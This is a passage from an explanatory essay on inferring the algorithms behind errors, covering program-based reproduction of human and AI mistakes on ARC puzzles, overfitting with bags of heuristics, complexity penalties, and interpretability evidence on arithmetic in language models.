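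The researchers used a published collection of answers from more than 1,700 people. They removed answers that were probably slips of the hand, such as grids with only one or two wrong cells, and answers that copied a grid from the puzzle. This left 7,402 wrong attempts on 723 puzzles.

Their method starts from a program that solves the puzzle correctly:

1. A language model receives the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong answer. It proposes changes to a few lines of the program that might produce this answer.
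2. A computer runs the changed program on the puzzle's test grid.
3. The researchers keep the program if its output matches the wrong answer. For grids of ten or more cells, they allow up to two cells to differ.

The language model made 15 proposals for each error, with limits of two, four and eight changed lines. The programs that the researchers kept had an average of 2.84 changed lines and reproduced 49.1% of the human attempts.

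As a baseline, LeGris and colleagues also tried every possible change to a single line of the correct programs for half of the puzzles, more than 16 million changes in all. These changes reproduced 25.8% of the wrong attempts on those puzzles, about half the 52.5% that the language model's proposals reproduced. The baseline does not show how often the language model could also reproduce a wrong grid that came from no rule at all. A researcher could test this by giving the model grids with randomly moved or recoloured shapes.

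The method reproduced slightly more of the machines' errors. LeGris and colleagues tested two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran the second at three settings for how much it reasons before answering. The share of errors reproduced ranged from 51.5% for Qwen to 62.8% for GPT-OSS at the lowest setting. The most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so there would be few errors to study in them.

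The programs behind people's errors were usually shorter than the correct ones. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, they were 19.1% shorter, compared with 5.2% when the language model had to reproduce the correct answer instead. GPT-OSS showed the same tendency, more strongly the less it reasoned. People and machines both most often erred by using the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. These regularities across thousands of errors are better evidence of systematic mistakes than any single program.

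But people and machines tended to fail on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, people's success rates had a rank correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with each machine's. The machines' correlations with one another were 0.49 to 0.82, although three of the four were the same model at different settings. LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the changes in the programs. Given one human error and one machine error from the same puzzle, the classifiers identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two machines that were more accurate than people, the classifiers were not reliably better than guessing. So people and machines may simplify in similar ways while finding different puzzles hard, and comparing which puzzles they fail on would miss that similarity.

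### Several programs can produce one error

The method found a median of two different programs for each error it reproduced. To find out how often it identifies the right one, LeGris and colleagues inserted known faults into correct programs and ran the method on the resulting 148 wrong grids. With a limit of three changed lines, it found a matching program for 99.3% of the grids, but its results included the exact program with the inserted fault only about two thirds of the time.

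In one case, the correct program turned single cells into 3×3 squares of a new colour, and the faulty version left the central cell in its old colour. A program can produce this mistake by applying the recolouring step only to the background cells around the centre, or by drawing the ring and skipping the step that fills it. A psychologist might explain the two mistakes differently, but both produce the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer which one occurred.

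This problem also affected the classification of errors. A language model sorted the faults into types, such as using the wrong feature or skipping a step. It named the right type for 85.1% of the errors when given the program that had produced them, and for 76.4% when given the programs the method had found. The inserted faults were also easier than the human errors, since 124 of the 148 needed only a one-line change.

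Reproducing an answer is weaker evidence than predicting one because the language model was given the answer before it proposed the program. If one program fails, the model can propose another, and the researcher keeps only the successes. A program fixed in advance has one chance on each new item. This is why it mattered that Brown and colleagues could use the bug they found in a pupil's five additions to predict the pupil's answers to two new ones.

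Such a test is difficult with ARC because each rule applies to only one puzzle. If a person wrongly colours the rightmost shape in one puzzle, that doesn't show what they will do in the next. A researcher could instead give the person a second test grid for the same puzzle and see whether they colour the rightmost shape again. Fourteen of the 400 puzzles given to the machines already have a second test grid, but the human participants attempted only the first.

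The examples shown with each puzzle provide a partial check on whether a program is the rule a person used, since the method does not use them to select programs. Only 22.6% of the reproduced human attempts correspond to programs that get at least one example right. LeGris and colleagues take these cases as a sign that people settle for a rule that explains part of the evidence. The other 77% are harder to interpret, because a person who works out a rule from two to five examples would normally choose one that fits at least one of them. Some people may have understood the rule and made a mistake in applying it, but in other cases the program is probably not the rule the person used.

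### A bag of heuristics can fit any errors

The risk of fitting errors after the fact is greatest for a bag of heuristics, because its partial rules can be combined in so many ways. Suppose a researcher describes addition problems by ten yes/no features, such as whether the first number is even or the answer is above 500, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. If these are equally common, about 91 of 100 random problems will have a combination that no other problem in the sample shares. A bag with a separate rule for each combination can then reproduce nearly any record of right and wrong answers, including one produced by coin flips.

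This objection applies to bags of heuristics that a researcher builds from the errors. Nikankin and colleagues instead derived theirs from neuron activity before looking at the errors, so they could test their prediction about which prompts the model would get wrong. The prediction turned out to be false.

Suppose a network follows the faulty carrying rule but lapses at random 10% of the time, and a researcher has 200 additions of 100 kinds, two of each. Half of the kinds are diagnostic. To guard against overfitting, the researcher fits the candidates to the first problem of each kind and holds back the second. The bag has one rule per kind, which repeats what the network did on the first problem.

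The table gives the average results. A match means the candidate and the network are both right or both wrong. The misfit is the log loss on the first 100 problems, with a lapse rate of 10% for the first two candidates and none for the bag. The penalty is explained below.

| Candidate | Matches on the first 100 | Misfit | Penalty | Total | Matches on the 100 held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries correctly | 50 | 120.4 | 3.0 | 123.4 | 50 |
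| Faulty carrying rule | 90 | 32.5 | 3.0 | 35.5 | 90 |
| Bag with one rule per kind | 100 | 0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 82 |

The bag matches the network more often than the faulty rule does on the problems used to build it, because it also copies the network's ten lapses. But the network is no more likely to lapse on new problems of those kinds than on others, so the bag matches it less often than the faulty rule does on the new problems. The bag matches the network there only if the network lapsed on both problems of a kind or on neither, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

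The held-back problems do not always favour simple rules. If the ten exceptions were lasting quirks of particular kinds of problem, the bag would match all 100 new results and the faulty rule would still match only 90. The researcher would then have good reason to believe that the network uses something like the bag.

### Penalties and fixed lists

When there are too few items to hold any back, a penalty for complexity can do a similar job. One simple version charges for the number of alternatives among which the researcher could have chosen:

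total = misfit + ln(number of alternatives)

The penalty is ln M because each of M equally plausible candidates starts with a probability of 1/M. If the faulty rule comes from a list of 20 candidates, its penalty is ln 20, or 3.0. A bag with 100 yes/no rules is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible bags, so its penalty is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3.

The penalty can also be too strict. If the network's exceptions were lasting quirks, the bag would be the better candidate, but it would have the lower total only after about 204 problems. Until then, its penalty would exceed the faulty rule's misfit.

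The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much evidence one ARC error can provide. The single-line search produced about 23,600 programs per puzzle that ran without failing. If three such changes could be combined freely, the penalty for choosing one combination would be about 28. A 3×3 grid with ten possible colours per cell has 10⁹ possible contents, so matching it exactly can be worth at most ln 10⁹, or 20.7. By this estimate, one small grid can't justify a program with three changes. The penalty is pessimistic, because many changes give the same output and some are far more plausible than others. Larger grids can provide more evidence, but wrong answers often resemble the correct one, which makes them easier to match. LeGris and colleagues do not yet weight rival programs by complexity, and they list this as a limitation.

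A comparison with a fixed list of candidate algorithms can only identify algorithms on that list. *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026) started with such a list to identify the strategies of pairs of people who had to coordinate their actions. It compared each pair's behaviour with a few expected programs and accepted a program if its consistency with the behaviour was above 0.7. If none qualified, it searched a large library of generated programs.

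A threshold for agreement that is safe for one program may be far too low for a library of programs. Suppose there are 20 trials with two possible actions, and an unrelated program has a 50% chance of matching each action. It will match more than 70% of them about 2% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 100 such programs exceeds 70% is 88%. With 100 trials, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

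The opposite risk is that the true strategy is missing from the list. The researchers argue that this is unlikely for the pairs they could not classify, because these pairs performed far worse than all the others. But poor performance doesn't rule out a missing strategy, since the pupil who wrote down the carry and forgot the units digit also did badly while following a fixed procedure.

### What evidence from inside the network adds

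Behavioural tests cannot separate two candidates that give the same answer to every possible item, but a researcher who can look inside the network can still test their intermediate steps. Suppose one candidate never carries after a nine because of a single faulty step, while the other gives the same answers through many partial rules. If the first is right, the network should contain a carry signal, and changing it should correct all the affected sums at once. If the second is right, changing any one part should correct only some of them. Nikankin and colleagues found partial drops in accuracy, which fit the second kind of mechanism.

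Internal evidence can also correct a misleading comparison of errors. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model Naganna and colleagues tested, got 21.0% of a set of multiplications right in symbols and 73.3% of the same ones right in Python code. With such different accuracies, the highest possible kappa between the model's results in the two formats is 0.18. Someone who saw only the two error profiles might think they came from unrelated systems.

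In Llama-3-8B, copying the activity of the shared neurons from a successful run into a failed one repaired 80% to 85% of the failures in multiplication, while copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none. The shared neurons matter in both formats. However, the researchers copied activity at the last position in the prompt and in the later layers, where the answer begins to be readable. That activity may already have contained the finished answer, in which case the repair shows little about how the model calculated it.

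Shared neurons also don't establish which algorithm the network uses. Naganna and colleagues labelled each neuron with the heuristics it seemed to follow, such as responding to answers in a certain range. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same labels for symbols, word problems and code. The labels overlapped much more than expected by chance, but a researcher who treated them as the network's actual rules would get a somewhat different bag of heuristics from each format.
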